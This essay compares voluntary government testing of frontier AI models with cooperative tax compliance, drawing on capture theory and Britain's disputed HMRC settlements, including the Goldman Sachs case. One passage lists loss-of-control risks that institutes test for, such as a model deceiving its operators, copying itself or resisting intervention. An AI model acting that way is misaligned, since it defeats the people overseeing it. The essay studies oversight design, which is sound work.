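# Can collaborative government testing of frontier AI models avoid regulatory capture?

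## Model testing by agreement, cooperative tax compliance and regulatory capture

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build them, and since November 2023 several governments have set up technical bodies to test them. These state AI institutes include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded an American institute announced in November 2023. Their best-known work is pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its developer releases it to the public. In both countries this testing began by agreement with the companies, and neither side was legally required to take part.

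A public body that examines companies by agreement has to stay on good terms with them, and a familiar question in regulation is whether it can do so and still judge them in the public's interest. Tax agencies have faced this question since the mid-2000s, when several began to offer large companies an arrangement called cooperative compliance. The company discloses its tax risks early, and in return the agency gives it lighter audits and early certainty about its tax position. Auditors, courts and researchers have since examined the results, so there are about twenty years of evidence from tax, compared with three from model testing.

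### What happens in a pre-deployment test

The test starts when a developer gives the institute's staff access to a model before its public release. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, call this early access essential because it lets governments and companies put safeguards in place before the release. The developer and the institute negotiate how deep the access goes. Outside evaluators of all kinds usually get access because a company has invited them or is paying them, and according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), the company controls the terms either way.

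What the testers then measure is clearest in the British case. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) names four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons;
- effects on society, among them manipulation, bias and damage to privacy;
- the strength of the model's safeguards, which testers attack with automated or hand-written methods, sometimes across the whole system and sometimes one component at a time;
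- loss of control, meaning the ability to deceive human operators, to copy itself or to adapt when people try to intervene.

A government has two reasons to test AI models itself. Some tests need secret knowledge, for instance about weapons, that only a state holds. Companies also do most of the testing of the best models internally, where nobody outside can verify the results.

The institute may share its findings with ministers, regulators, the company, foreign governments and the public, but its founding paper commits it only to sharing them "appropriately", which leaves it to decide who sees what. The paper also says that the institute is "not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the British institute therefore cannot compel disclosure, demand changes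 to a model or block a release, even after a bad result, and that a company can withdraw its cooperation at any time. The first American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers either.

That leaves the institutes to rely on persuasion. A developer that learns of a weakness may fix it, and a minister who learns of one may act. Araujo and colleagues suspect that government status itself helped the institutes win access, because a company that refuses a voluntary request risks a stricter rule later. A newer American arrangement, under Executive Order 14409, differs somewhat. It concerns "covered frontier models", which are those that the National Security Agency judges to pass a classified threshold of cyber capability.

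### The bargain in cooperative compliance

Ordinary tax administration relies on legal obligation. A company files a return with the information the law requires, and the agency may then ask questions, correct the figures and collect what is due. By the early 2000s, this approach was failing against aggressive tax planning. *Study into the Role of Tax Intermediaries* (2008), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy states, describes the usual cycle. An adviser devised a scheme and sold it, competitors copied it, and the agency saw it only when the returns came in, often a year or two after the transactions. By the time the agency had a response, the advisers might already be selling the next version.

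The heads of the tax agencies had ordered the study at a meeting in Seoul in September 2006, and they asked mainly about the advisers. The study focused on the clients instead, on the grounds that large companies decide for themselves how much tax risk to take. If agencies could reduce the demand for schemes, the supply would shrink too.

The team proposed an "enhanced relationship". A company would go beyond its legal duties and disclose any transaction whose tax treatment was materially uncertain, preferably while the deal was under way and at the latest when it filed its return. The agency would offer an understanding of business, impartiality, a sense of proportion, openness and quick answers. The company would learn its tax position early and face fewer speculative audits. A company that kept to the legal minimum could expect more auditing, because the agency would know less about it.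 Businesses asked for detailed rules on what to disclose, but the team refused, arguing that trust has to rest on broad principles.

Ireland already had such a programme. From September 2005 its tax agency invited selected large companies to agree a compliance plan with a named case manager. The agency then limited its interventions to those in the plan, unless a significant new issue came up or the case manager had reason to think the company had not been open. More than 80 companies had joined by November 2007. The agency had left high-risk companies out of the first phase, and it had not yet evaluated the programme when the OECD recommended the approach. The favourable evidence in the OECD study was anecdotal and came from the agency's own managers.

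Five years later, the OECD replaced the term "enhanced relationship" with "co-operative compliance". *Cooperative compliance initiatives as a preventative mechanism* (Quiñones, Mosquera Valderrama and Huiskers-Stoop, 2022) explains that the old term described only a process, while the new one also states the goal of paying the right amount of tax at the right time. The OECD's *Co-operative Compliance* (2013), which drew on a survey of 21 tax agencies according to *OECD releases framework for co-operative tax compliance* (Nevius, 2013), also gave new weight to the tax control framework, a company's internal system for finding and managing its tax risks. If that system is sound, the agency can rely on the company's tax return and check less of it. In principle, this gives trust an objective basis, but it also makes the agency depend on a system that the company built and runs.

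By then commentators had begun to doubt whether officials in such programmes could stay impartial. A chapter of the OECD's *Co-operative Compliance* says officials should be open with a company while keeping a critical attitude towards it. It also acknowledges that confidentiality helps companies talk freely but makes it harder to assure outsiders that the agency is impartial. Quiñones and colleagues favour the approach but want safeguards against the wider discretion and closer contact it brings. Majdańska's *An Analysis of Cooperative Compliance Programmes* (2021) treats capture as a risk of the design and includes ombudsmen and independent commissions among the possible remedies.

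### Why tax is a useful comparison

Supervising large companies' taxes is unusually similar to supervising frontier AI. In both cases, the agency deals with the same few very large firms year after year and needs information that they have good commercial reasons to keep secret.

The experts also come from a small pool. Britain's tax agency, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), had 32 externally recruited tax specialists in its large-business service in September 2007 and was recruiting eight more, from accounting firms and industry. The OECD team studying the role of major law and accounting firms in tax avoidance included people on short attachments from such firms. State AI institutes also recruit from industry, along with universities and civil society. None of this is improper, and an agency without such people would probably understand very little of what it was examining.

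A tax agency can demand documents and correct a company's tax bill when cooperation fails, while a state AI institute usually has no comparable legal powers.

### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture here means a regulator persistently serving the interests of those it oversees at the public's expense. As *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, the process need not be corrupt. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes capture as the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". That is too broad for judging a testing programme, because a company that talks a regulator out of a plain mistake would count as having captured it.

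Capture can work through material rewards, through information or through culture.

Material capture works through money and jobs. An evaluator paid by the company it evaluates has a conflict of interest. A publicly funded state institute avoids this conflict, but its staff may still hope to work for a developer.

Informational capture arises when the regulator knows only what the firm chooses to show it. This may be the most serious form of capture for model testing, because the company can withhold the model itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how outside assessors in general may feel pressure to avoid or soften findings that would put their access to the next model at risk. Other fields of auditing face the same pressure and reduce it with mandatory audits and standard terms.

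Cultural capture occurs when officials come to share a company's outlook, which may happen without anyone intending it if they spend years with its staff. The advice on tax compliance and on AI testing conflicts here. The OECD study recommended continuity between officials and companies, because familiarity builds trust, and encouraged joint training with business. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators who work inside AI companies, because familiarity biases judgement. Both are probably right about the effect of familiarity, so an agency has to choose how much familiarity to accept.

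Araujo and colleagues warned of these risks in October 2024, when the oldest AI institutes were less than a year old. They reported concerns that close ties might weaken oversight, especially where it rested on commitments that the companies had devised themselves, and that a working voluntary arrangement might reduce political support for binding rules. They based the warning on incentives and cited no instance of an institute softening a result. They recommended that institutes be transparent and leave regulation to other agencies. Companies would gain less from capturing an institute without regulatory powers, but the institute would also have little recourse if a company refused to cooperate. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) repeats the warning, but also reports that the British institute has gained access that no other independent body has had. Both the access and the risk of capture come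 from the institute's close relationship with companies. The dispute has since moved to publication. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* already reports tension over what those evaluators may publish.

Leniency and honest agreement both look like capture from outside, and the press release might be the same in all three cases. Leniency is treatment milder than the rules or the evidence call for, whatever the cause. In honest agreement, the agency sides with the company because the company is right. Suppose a tax agency drops a claim for £100 million. The decision was honest if the agency's lawyers had advised that the claim would fail in court, and the OECD study says that an impartial agency should drop such a claim.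 If they had advised that it would succeed, the agency was lenient, perhaps because it was short of staff or tired of a long dispute. Only a pattern of lenient decisions that favour companies at the public's expense amounts to capture.

### Four tests

Motives are hard to observe, so it makes sense to look at conduct. Four questions apply to any of these programmes. One bad answer does not prove capture, since each has innocent explanations, but several bad answers over several years are hard to explain away.

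1. Are findings softened or withheld? In tax this means comparing what the specialists thought was due with what the agency settled for. In model testing it means comparing the test results with what the institute told ministers and the public. Some silence is justified: a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers.

2. Do insiders get terms that others do not? Lighter auditing in return for disclosure is part of the bargain in cooperative compliance. A lower tax bill on the same facts is not, because the law is meant to be the same for everyone. The equivalent in model testing would be easier tests for a cooperative developer, or a say over the wording of results that its rivals do not get.

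3. Does the agency ever act against a partner? Many agencies hold a reserve power, a legal power to compel or punish that they seldom use. Rare use may mean that companies behave well. If an agency knows of serious failures and still never uses it, reluctance is the likelier explanation. An institute without such a power can at least publish an unwelcome result or refuse to endorse a company's account of a test.

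4. Can an outsider check? Many agencies have an internal safeguard, separation of roles, under which those who negotiate with a company do not approve the result. It helps, but the people on both sides of the line still work for the same agency. Tax secrecy and national security both rule out opening every file to the public, so the practical question is whether someone independent, such as a judge or a state auditor, can read the whole file and report on it without the agency's permission.

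## Why the conditions for cooperation also allow capture

An agency that fears capture can keep its officials at a distance from the companies by rotating inspectors, replacing their discretion with detailed rules, and having them cover several industries instead of one. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued in *Responsive Regulation* that these measures also hinder cooperation. The book developed the argument of their 1991 article *Tripartism*, and many tax scholars have since used its ideas to defend cooperative programmes.

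### Repeated dealings, trust and discretion

Ayres and Braithwaite borrow an example from the political scientist John Scholz about a company that emits sulphur. The law requires a scrubber, but the company knows a cheaper way to clean its emissions. If the agency accepts the cheaper method and the company applies it in good faith, the company removes 100 tons a year for $2 million. If the agency insists on every rule and the company does the legal minimum, it removes 75 tons for $3 million, so both sides do better by cooperating.

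Each side could do even better by exploiting the other. If the company evades while the agency trusts it, the company spends only $1 million and removes 50 tons. If the agency lets the company use its own method and then demands the scrubber as well, the agency gets 125 tons removed and the company pays $4 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single encounter, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

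Repeated dealings can encourage cooperation, because a company that will meet the same inspector next year has something to lose by cheating now. Trust helps too, since a company will only admit a problem to an inspector it thinks will not exploit the admission. The inspector also needs discretion to overlook a technical breach in return for real improvement.

The conditions that support cooperation are equally useful to a company that wants to capture its regulator. Repeated dealings give a company and an official time to learn whether the other would accept a corrupt bargain, and that bargain is worth more to both if they can renew it every year. An official who trusts the company checks less, and one with the discretion to overlook a technical breach can also overlook a serious one.

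Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had earlier studied 96 Australian regulators. The regulators that preferred cooperation to prosecution tended to oversee few companies in a single industry, send the same inspectors back to the same companies, and employ many people from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that one would expect this pattern if cooperation grows out of repeated dealings, but also if the companies had captured the regulators. The cooperative tax programmes have much the same features, including named case managers and specialists from accounting firms.

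### The enforcement pyramid

The book's best-known proposal is the enforcement pyramid. An agency starts with persuasion, which makes up most of its work. If persuasion fails, the agency escalates to a warning letter, then civil fines, prosecution, suspension of the company's licence, and finally revocation. A company that starts to comply can expect the agency to become cooperative again.

The middle penalties matter as much as the harshest one. An agency that can only punish a television station by taking it off the air will almost never do so, because the penalty is far too severe for most offences, and the station knows this. Graduated penalties also discourage stalling, because a company has good reason to wait if it can negotiate the same deal later.

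Ayres and Braithwaite expect an agency's strong powers to make persuasion more effective, even if the agency rarely uses them. They describe a group of Australian regulators, the "benign big guns", that could close down whole businesses and hardly ever did. The argument for holding such a power in reserve depends on companies believing that the agency would use it if necessary. It is natural to doubt that companies believed this about the sanctions that Britain's tax agency left unused.

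Enforcement powers can also encourage corruption. In the Australian data, corruption was more common where an agency had close relations with the firms it regulated and regularly imposed sanctions, perhaps because firms have no reason to bribe an official who never punishes anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite call these data highly speculative.

### A worked example

The effect of an agency's powers is easiest to see in a simple repeated game. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

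A company and an agency deal with each other every year. The company's yearly payoff is 3 when both cooperate, 5 when it evades while the agency cooperates, and 1 when both are hostile. The agency threatens to respond to any evasion with lasting hostility.

Let δ be the company's discount factor, meaning the value it places today on one unit of payoff next year. An impatient company has a low δ, and so does a company that expects the relationship to end soon. Cooperating every year is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Evading brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good when

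3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So the company keeps to the bargain if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

Lasting hostility is an extreme threat, and Ayres and Braithwaite prefer an agency that forgives, but forgiveness weakens the threat. If the agency returned to cooperation after two hostile years, δ would have to be at least about 0.62 to deter a company. A single hostile year would not deter any company that discounts the future at all.

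This assumes that the agency would carry out its threat. Suppose that tolerating evasion is worth 0.5 a year to the agency, since it still learns something and the company still does part of what it should. If the agency can audit by force, hostility is worth 1 to it, so the threat is credible. If the company can shut the agency out, hostility is worth 0, and the agency does better by tolerating the evasion. The company can predict this, so however patient it is, it evades every year and receives 5 instead of 3.

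Nobody in this second case has taken a bribe or changed sides. Officials who care only about the public may still tolerate evasion because they would otherwise learn nothing. Outside evaluators of AI models who depend on a developer's invitation may face the same choice. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge this gap in their theory, noting that their game contains a "hidden assumption" that the agency can punish as effectively as the company can.

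### Where an agency's sympathy comes from

An agency with ample legal powers may still be unwilling to use them. Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as a change in what the agency cares about. A captured agency gives weight α to the company's payoff and 1 − α to its original, public-minded payoff.

The worked example changes if the agency that can audit by force gives weight α to the company's payoff and 1 − α to its own public-minded payoff. Hostility is worth 1 to both sides, so its value to the agency stays at 1 whatever the weight. Tolerated evasion is worth 0.5 to the public-minded agency and 5 to the company, so its weighted value is 0.5(1 − α) + 5α, or 0.5 + 4.5α. The agency therefore prefers tolerating evasion to hostility once α exceeds one-ninth. The exact fraction depends on invented numbers, but in general, the more a company gains from evasion, the less sympathy the agency needs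 to have for the company before it tolerates that evasion.

Some sympathy is useful, though. An agency that cares about the company's costs will not accept the cheaper method and then demand the scrubber anyway, and this can turn a hostile relationship into a cooperative one. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture", a confusing name because the public gains too. Sympathy is harmful when it makes an agency stop responding to cheating. Ayres and Braithwaite want a professional culture in which colleagues disapprove of officials who let cheating go unpunished and of those who take advantage of a cooperative company.

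In their formal model, a company buys sympathy by lobbying, but they also mention a more ordinary source of it. Most people dislike conflict, and regulators face more of it than most. An official may give way simply to have a quieter working life, without the company spending anything.

Another suspected source is the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the companies they regulate. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, has observed that critics of the practice have long relied more on anecdote than on evidence. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992), a study of Australian nursing-home inspectors, is an early exception. It found that three attitudes people tend to lump together as capture were distinct: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes had in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness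 about enforcement.

Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. But hoping to get a job in the industry later, rather than having worked there before, predicted whether inspectors identified and sympathized with it. This suggests that an agency can recruit from industry if it accepts some loss of toughness, and that it should worry at least as much about where its staff want to work next. The hope of a job is also hard to police because it requires no explicit bargain. The study measured attitudes, so it doesn't show how far sympathetic inspectors actually treated bad homes more gently.

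### A third party with the power to object

Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism as a remedy for capture, in which a public-interest group joins the agency and the company as a full participant. The group sees everything the agency sees, takes part in negotiations, and has the same right to sue or prosecute. If the agency tolerates evasion, the group can bring the case itself, so a company that wants to cheat safely has to win over both.

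The group could be captured too. Ayres and Braithwaite propose competition as a safeguard. The group's members should be able to replace their representatives, and rival groups should be able to take its place. This only works if the members get information about the deals.

Ayres and Braithwaite's clearest case is workplace safety. An elected union representative accompanies the inspector, receives the reports, and can take action against the employer if the inspector does not. Most Australian states had moved in this direction by the time of their book. They find it harder to say who could fill this role in American corporate tax, and suggest Citizens for Tax Justice, a campaign group, without much confidence. They argue that most business regulation exists because some outside group demanded it, whereas states make tax law to meet their own needs. Tax secrecy is another obstacle.

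Companies object that such groups would be zealots. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding the groups makes them zealous, because a group that cannot tell whether a company is cooperating does best to attack it every time. Scholz did find that workplace-safety enforcement across 34 American states was less effective where labour was more involved. But he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and bad enforcement may well cause complaints.

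The bigger problem may be that people who have a right to object lack the expertise or confidence to use it. Joseph Rees studied an American experiment with joint safety committees, in which workers and managers settled most problems quickly and without consulting the rulebook. When they disagreed, managers sometimes announced what the rules required without giving reasons, and the workers deferred to them.

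The book describes its case for tripartism as "purely theoretical". In *Responsive regulation*, on his website, Braithwaite makes the stronger claim that without a third party, regulation will be "captured and corrupted by money power". That is too strong as a general law. The worked example supports the narrower claim that an outsider helps if it can impose a penalty that the agency cannot or will not.

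### When both sides gain from a tax programme

A company and a tax agency can cooperate without goodwill. *When are enhanced relationship tax compliance programs mutually beneficial?* (De Simone, Sansing and Seidman, 2013) models a company and an agency that remain adversaries. The company chooses which tax positions to claim, some with stronger legal support than others, and the agency chooses which to challenge. The agency spends money on audits, and the company spends money on compliance. The model compares how the two behave inside and outside an enhanced relationship programme.

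In many settings, both the company and the agency gain from the programme. The company is less likely to claim a position with weak support, the agency is less likely to challenge one with strong support, and together they spend less on audits and compliance. Both also find the programme more attractive if the agency gets better at identifying uncertain positions. An agency that begins to rely on disclosure therefore has good reason to keep its own ability to detect what a company has not disclosed. The 2012 working paper of the same title adds that some socially beneficial programmes never start because one side would lose by joining.

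An arrangement that benefits both participants may not benefit everyone else. If a company evades tax and an agency tolerates it to avoid a fight, both may be content, at other taxpayers' expense.

Better detection can also increase the behaviour it is meant to catch. *A Strategic Perspective on the Corporate Tax Function and Tax Enforcement* (Dyck, 2025) models an ordinary audit in which software gives the auditor a signal about risky tax planning, and the auditor then decides whether to pay for a full investigation. If investigations are expensive for the agency, better software leads to more of them and deters risky planning. If they are already cheap, better software can reduce the auditor's incentive to investigate, and risky planning increases. Dyck also shows that a company's board may use a tax control framework to make risky planning easier, which is a problem for agencies that check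 companies less because they have one.

### Doubts about the models

In the repeated game, the agency knows whether the company has cheated, but real agencies often do not. Ayres and Braithwaite note that companies can complicate their affairs on purpose. Complicated law may also make evasion harder to distinguish from honest disagreement. Schipp (2024), in *Too Complex to Cooperate?*, compared 57 countries and found that tax compliance was generally better in those with cooperative programmes. Countries with a programme had 4.83% less non-compliance where tax procedures were very complex, but 4.73% more where the tax code itself was very complex. Countries do not adopt these programmes at random, so the programmes may not have caused either difference. Still, the second figure is a reason for caution about cooperating with large companies, whose disputes usually concern the most complex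 parts of the code.

The game also treats every breach as a calculation. Companies break rules through ignorance and bad management too, and threats do little about either.

Threats may even do harm. Austaxpolicy, a tax-policy blog, reports a 2014 survey of 271 large Dutch organisations about their tax agency. Those that saw the agency as more powerful were less willing to comply voluntarily, and their willingness was also less closely linked to trust. This is evidence against frequent threats, but weaker evidence against holding powers in reserve, because an organisation that had already clashed with the agency might both rate it as powerful and resent it. The survey was also part of the agency's own research, and only 34 of the organisations were in the group that saw its power as high.

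Osofsky (2012) raised another objection in *Some Realism About Responsive Tax Administration*, arguing that enthusiasm for the theory exceeded the evidence, which was ambiguous, and that the US tax agency had adopted its persuasion but neglected its deterrence. The agency had about 250,000 large business taxpayers and lacked the resources to use the full range from persuasion to punishment with all of them. Ayres and Braithwaite would probably have agreed that this neglect was a mistake, since they had called it "naive" to reject punishment.

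## Britain's tax settlements with large companies

HMRC adopted cooperative compliance in 2006. It gave each of its largest corporate taxpayers a named official, who coordinated all of the agency's work on that company. It also set up the High Risk Corporates Programme for companies with many old disputes. Senior officials negotiated with each company's board to settle everything outstanding on a short timetable.

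A year later HMRC published rules for its negotiators, the Litigation and Settlement Strategy. Negotiators had to deal with each dispute on its merits and could not roll several into one undivided payment. If a dispute turned on a single point of law, they had to collect all of the disputed tax or none of it, because a court would award all or none. If a range of figures was plausible, they could not accept materially less than they would reasonably expect to win in court.

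A programme board made up of directors and lawyers had to agree unanimously to the largest settlements. Any single issue worth more than £250 million also needed the approval of two of HMRC's commissioners, the five officials ultimately responsible for collecting tax. HMRC's procedures therefore already separated roles before the dispute over its settlements began.

### The 2011 audit

In February 2011, the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that taxpayers could see little of how HMRC resolved disputes with large companies. The National Audit Office, which audits government departments for Parliament, then examined 27 settlements with 21 companies, covering issues worth £8.8 billion. It chose mainly the largest cases, plus any whose handling had raised specific concerns. The auditors checked whether HMRC had followed its procedures but did not work out how much tax each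 company owed.

The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2010-11 Accounts* (2011) found that HMRC had followed its rules in a substantial majority of the cases, but not in four of the largest settlements. In those four, it had reduced the team working on the case and sent the settlement to the commissioners without going to the programme board first. In two of them, one of the two commissioners who approved the settlement had also helped to negotiate it. In another, both commissioners had helped to negotiate it, so nobody independent examined the deal before HMRC signed it.

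HMRC replied that each of the four cases concerned a single issue with a range of possible outcomes, and that the board would have added nothing because such senior people were already involved. But when the auditors returned to the four cases a year later, they found several tax issues in every one, and the main issue in one of them was an all-or-nothing dispute of the kind the board normally handled.

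The audit also found smaller gaps. In one company's settlement, HMRC conceded more than £400 million in total, but the case never went to the commissioners because no single issue exceeded £250 million. In another case, a company pressed for a quick answer, so HMRC emailed the proposal to the board and went ahead although some members had not replied.

The programme had brought in £9.2 billion by March 2011 and helped to reduce a large backlog. HMRC's own review found that companies in the programme had become more open and had cut back on aggressive tax avoidance. HMRC could not tell how much of this change was due to the programme, because the economy, the case law and the rules on disclosing avoidance schemes had all changed over the same period.

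### Goldman Sachs and the whistleblower

One of the smaller settlements, with Goldman Sachs, caused the most trouble. Goldman had paid some staff bonuses through a trust and share options, and argued that it owed little or no employer's National Insurance, a payroll tax, on those bonuses. More than 20 other companies that had used the same scheme settled in 2005 by paying the tax in full without interest. Goldman refused those terms, and HMRC warned it that interest would continue to build up.

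On 19 November 2010 Dave Hartnett, HMRC's most senior tax official, and several colleagues met Goldman to resolve six outstanding issues. Goldman agreed to pay the National Insurance in full, and HMRC agreed to waive the interest. According to the High Court judgment by Nicol (2013) in *UK Uncut Legal Action Ltd v HMRC*, Hartnett mistakenly believed there was a legal obstacle to charging interest, and he had not asked the lawyers who were litigating the case. The officials forgot that the programme board had to approve the deal, so they didn't mention this to Goldman. HMRC also seems to have kept no note of the meeting.

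The board met on 30 November and accepted everything except the waiver of interest. Goldman protested that it already had a deal and threatened to withdraw from a voluntary tax code for banks, just after the Chancellor of the Exchequer had announced that the 15 largest banks had signed it. In an email on 7 December, Hartnett wrote that the risks included "major embarrassment" to the Chancellor, to HMRC and to himself. HMRC's senior lawyers met the next day and found it hard to justify a settlement without interest. On 9 December Hartnett, who had made the mistake, reviewed it with another commissioner, Melanie Dawes, and they decided to let the deal stand.

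Osita Mba, a solicitor at HMRC, wrote in confidence to the National Audit Office and two parliamentary committees in 2011 about the missing interest. He said Hartnett had agreed the deal with a handshake (Craggs, 2011, *Goldman Sachs, Whistleblowing and HMRC*). HMRC began disciplinary proceedings after the Public Accounts Committee's evidence revealed Mba's part. According to Accountancy Age's *HMRC whistleblower faces investigation* (2011), he could enter HMRC's offices only if his line manager escorted him.

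HMRC also used powers under a surveillance law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act. Its investigators examined Mba's belongings, emails, internet searches and phone calls, and his then wife's phone records. They wanted to know whether he had spoken to a Guardian journalist, which he had not, according to the newspaper's *HMRC's use of powers against whistleblower 'indefensible', say MPs*. Techdirt's *UK Anti-Terror Powers Abused To Hunt Down Whistleblower* reports that HMRC's chief executive, Lin Homer, told the committee about the phone records. Whatever one thinks of the Goldman settlement, this is the worst part of HMRC's conduct, because Mba had used the channels that whistleblowing law provides and his treatment would discourage anyone else at HMRC from doing the same.

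### The committee's report

The committee published its conclusions on 20 December 2011. The committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, called them "a damning indictment of HMRC" in UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on handling of tax disputes* (2011). The committee said that HMRC had left itself open to suspicion that its relations with large companies were "too cosy". The full statement, in Tax Research UK's *The Parliamentary Accounts Committee report on HMRC* (2011), also says that senior officials gave imprecise, inconsistent and potentially misleading answers. The auditor had put the interest lost in the Goldman settlement at up to £8 million, while Mba thought it could be up to £20 million.

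HMRC (2011) denied systemic failures and said that the committee had relied on "partial information". The information was partial because HMRC was withholding the rest. HMRC argued that giving Parliament confidential details about a company would be unlawful because it would make tax harder to collect. The committee replied that the law contained no absolute bar and that the commissioners had chosen to keep the details secret. Mba pointed out, as Tax Journal reported, that HMRC relied on the same legal provision when it issued press releases about people convicted of tax offences.

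### How a retired judge tested the settlements

The National Audit Office had a legal right to read the files that HMRC would not show the committee. It re-examined five settlements, worth £3.6 billion in total. Four had bypassed the programme board, and the fifth was with Goldman. The office hired Sir Andrew Park, a retired High Court judge with long experience of tax cases. Park read HMRC's case papers, sent it written questions, and was satisfied that he had seen everything he needed.

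Park mainly asked whether HMRC had received too little. The National Audit Office's *Settling large tax disputes* (2012) explains that a settlement counted as reasonable if it was at least as good as the result HMRC might have expected from litigation. The expected result depended on the strength of HMRC's case, the possible outcomes and their likelihood, and the time and cost of going to court. The amount also had to fall within the range that tax law allowed.

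The comparison can be written as a rough formula. Suppose HMRC claims an amount T, has a probability p of winning all of it and would spend c on the litigation. A settlement S then passes if

S ≥ pT − c.

For a hypothetical £1 billion claim with a 40% chance of winning and litigation costs of £10 million, any settlement of £390 million or more is reasonable. Park relied on judgement instead of a formula, and the National Audit Office published no probabilities.

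All five settlements passed. In three of them, with companies the auditors called A, B and C, the main issue was transfer pricing, meaning the prices companies in the same group charge each other. A group can move profit to a low-tax country by having its British company charge a subsidiary there too little. The law lets HMRC recalculate the profit using the prices unconnected companies would have agreed, but experts may disagree widely about those prices.

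All three companies accepted large increases in their taxable profits. Company C's tax and interest rose by almost £750 million on transfer pricing alone. With companies A and B, HMRC gave up two more ambitious arguments. The first was that the subsidiaries' profits should be taxed as if the parent had earned them, which Park thought would probably have failed. The second was that the courts should disregard the contracts between the companies. No court had ruled on that argument, and Park expected that in company A's case it would have taken years and gone to the Supreme Court. He considered company B's settlement relatively good for HMRC because, on first reading, he had found the company's pricing arguments more persuasive.

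Park was less comfortable with one part of company C's settlement. HMRC had used its discretionary powers to avoid taxing the same profits twice. He thought this was fair but that it must have stretched those powers to the limit. HMRC's lawyers had given their advice on this point only orally.

### Companies D and E

Company D's subsidiary in another European country had received billions of euros in interest and paid little or no tax on it. HMRC claimed British tax on that income. After years of litigation, the company had two defences left and would owe nothing if either succeeded.

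HMRC had to defeat both defences to win. If it had a 60% chance of defeating each, and the two were independent, its chance of winning would be only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Settling for half the claim would then be better than going to court. Park thought company D had a good chance on both defences. The company agreed to pay well over £1 billion on this issue, and he called that a good settlement.

The settlement was hard to reconcile with HMRC's own rules, however. The dispute was all-or-nothing, and HMRC had settled for less than the full amount. Park thought that if this broke the rule against splitting the difference, the rule was at fault, not the settlement. HMRC also let the company pay part of the money over five years without interest. Park accepted this because the company was unwilling to pay more, and demanding more might have ended the talks. The procedure was also poor, because the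 same two commissioners negotiated and approved the settlement, and the programme board never saw it.

The National Audit Office did not name company D. Its history fits Vodafone's, but the identification is an inference. The auditors mention Vodafone's litigation over the same rules when they describe company C. Vodafone's deal was certainly among those disputed, since *Information Commissioner investigates HMRC over whistleblower enquiry* (Craggs, 2012) lists it with Goldman's as one of the alleged "sweetheart deals".

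Company E was Goldman Sachs, as HMRC's barrister later confirmed in court. Park said the waiver of interest would not have been reasonable on its own, because the other companies using the scheme had settled five years earlier. But the meeting had covered six issues. Five involved specific sums, and HMRC received everything it claimed on three. A concession on interest may have persuaded the bank to give way on the others, so Park judged the whole settlement reasonable. He also thought the settlement almost certainly bound HMRC, which had therefore been right not to reopen it.

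This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rule against package deals. HMRC had defined a package deal narrowly, as a single payment not divided among the issues, and the Goldman settlement did not fit that definition. But when the rules came out in 2007, Hartnett himself wrote that they allowed "no horsetrading between unrelated points". If the settlement was reasonable because a concession on one issue secured agreement on others, it involved horse-trading in the ordinary sense.

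Park's standard also has limits. It compares a settlement with litigation of the same dispute, and gives little weight to how other companies might respond. Goldman held out five years longer than the companies that settled in 2005, received the same terms on its National Insurance, and had the use of the money in the meantime. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they would gain by stalling. The standard is also easier to meet if litigation is slow and expensive, so an agency that could not afford to go to court might find even poor settlements reasonable.

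Still, the review is strong evidence that HMRC had not given away large sums. These were the settlements critics had most reason to suspect, and an experienced outsider with full access to the files found them all defensible.

### The UK Uncut case

UK Uncut Legal Action, a group that campaigns against tax avoidance, sued HMRC over the Goldman settlement in December 2011. The court allowed it to seek only a declaration that HMRC had acted unlawfully, which would have left the deal in place. Mr Justice Nicol dismissed the claim in May 2013.

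He agreed with Park that HMRC had dealt with each issue separately and so had not broken its rules on settlements. He thought those rules did not, in any case, cover the decision of 9 December, when the commissioners had to choose whether to go back on an apparent agreement.

HMRC admitted that Hartnett should not have considered the Chancellor's embarrassment, but the judge, Nicol, was satisfied that the decision would have been the same anyway. Hartnett denied that concern for his own reputation had influenced him. Nicol accepted this because UK Uncut had not asked to cross-examine Hartnett, but he still called the settlement "not a glorious episode in the history of the Revenue".

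For cooperative programmes, the most important part of the judgment is that it leaves room for an agency to make concessions to an aggressive company to keep it cooperative. UK Uncut argued that Goldman should not benefit from having been difficult to deal with. The judge held that HMRC could lawfully consider its relationship with the bank, the bank's threat to leave the code, and HMRC's own reputation for keeping promises. Parliament had given the commissioners wide discretion over how to collect tax, and UK Uncut had not argued that their decision was irrational.

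The judge relied on Park's review for his view that taxpayers had not lost out, and he had no reason to repeat Park's work. The judgment was therefore not a fully independent check on the amount either.

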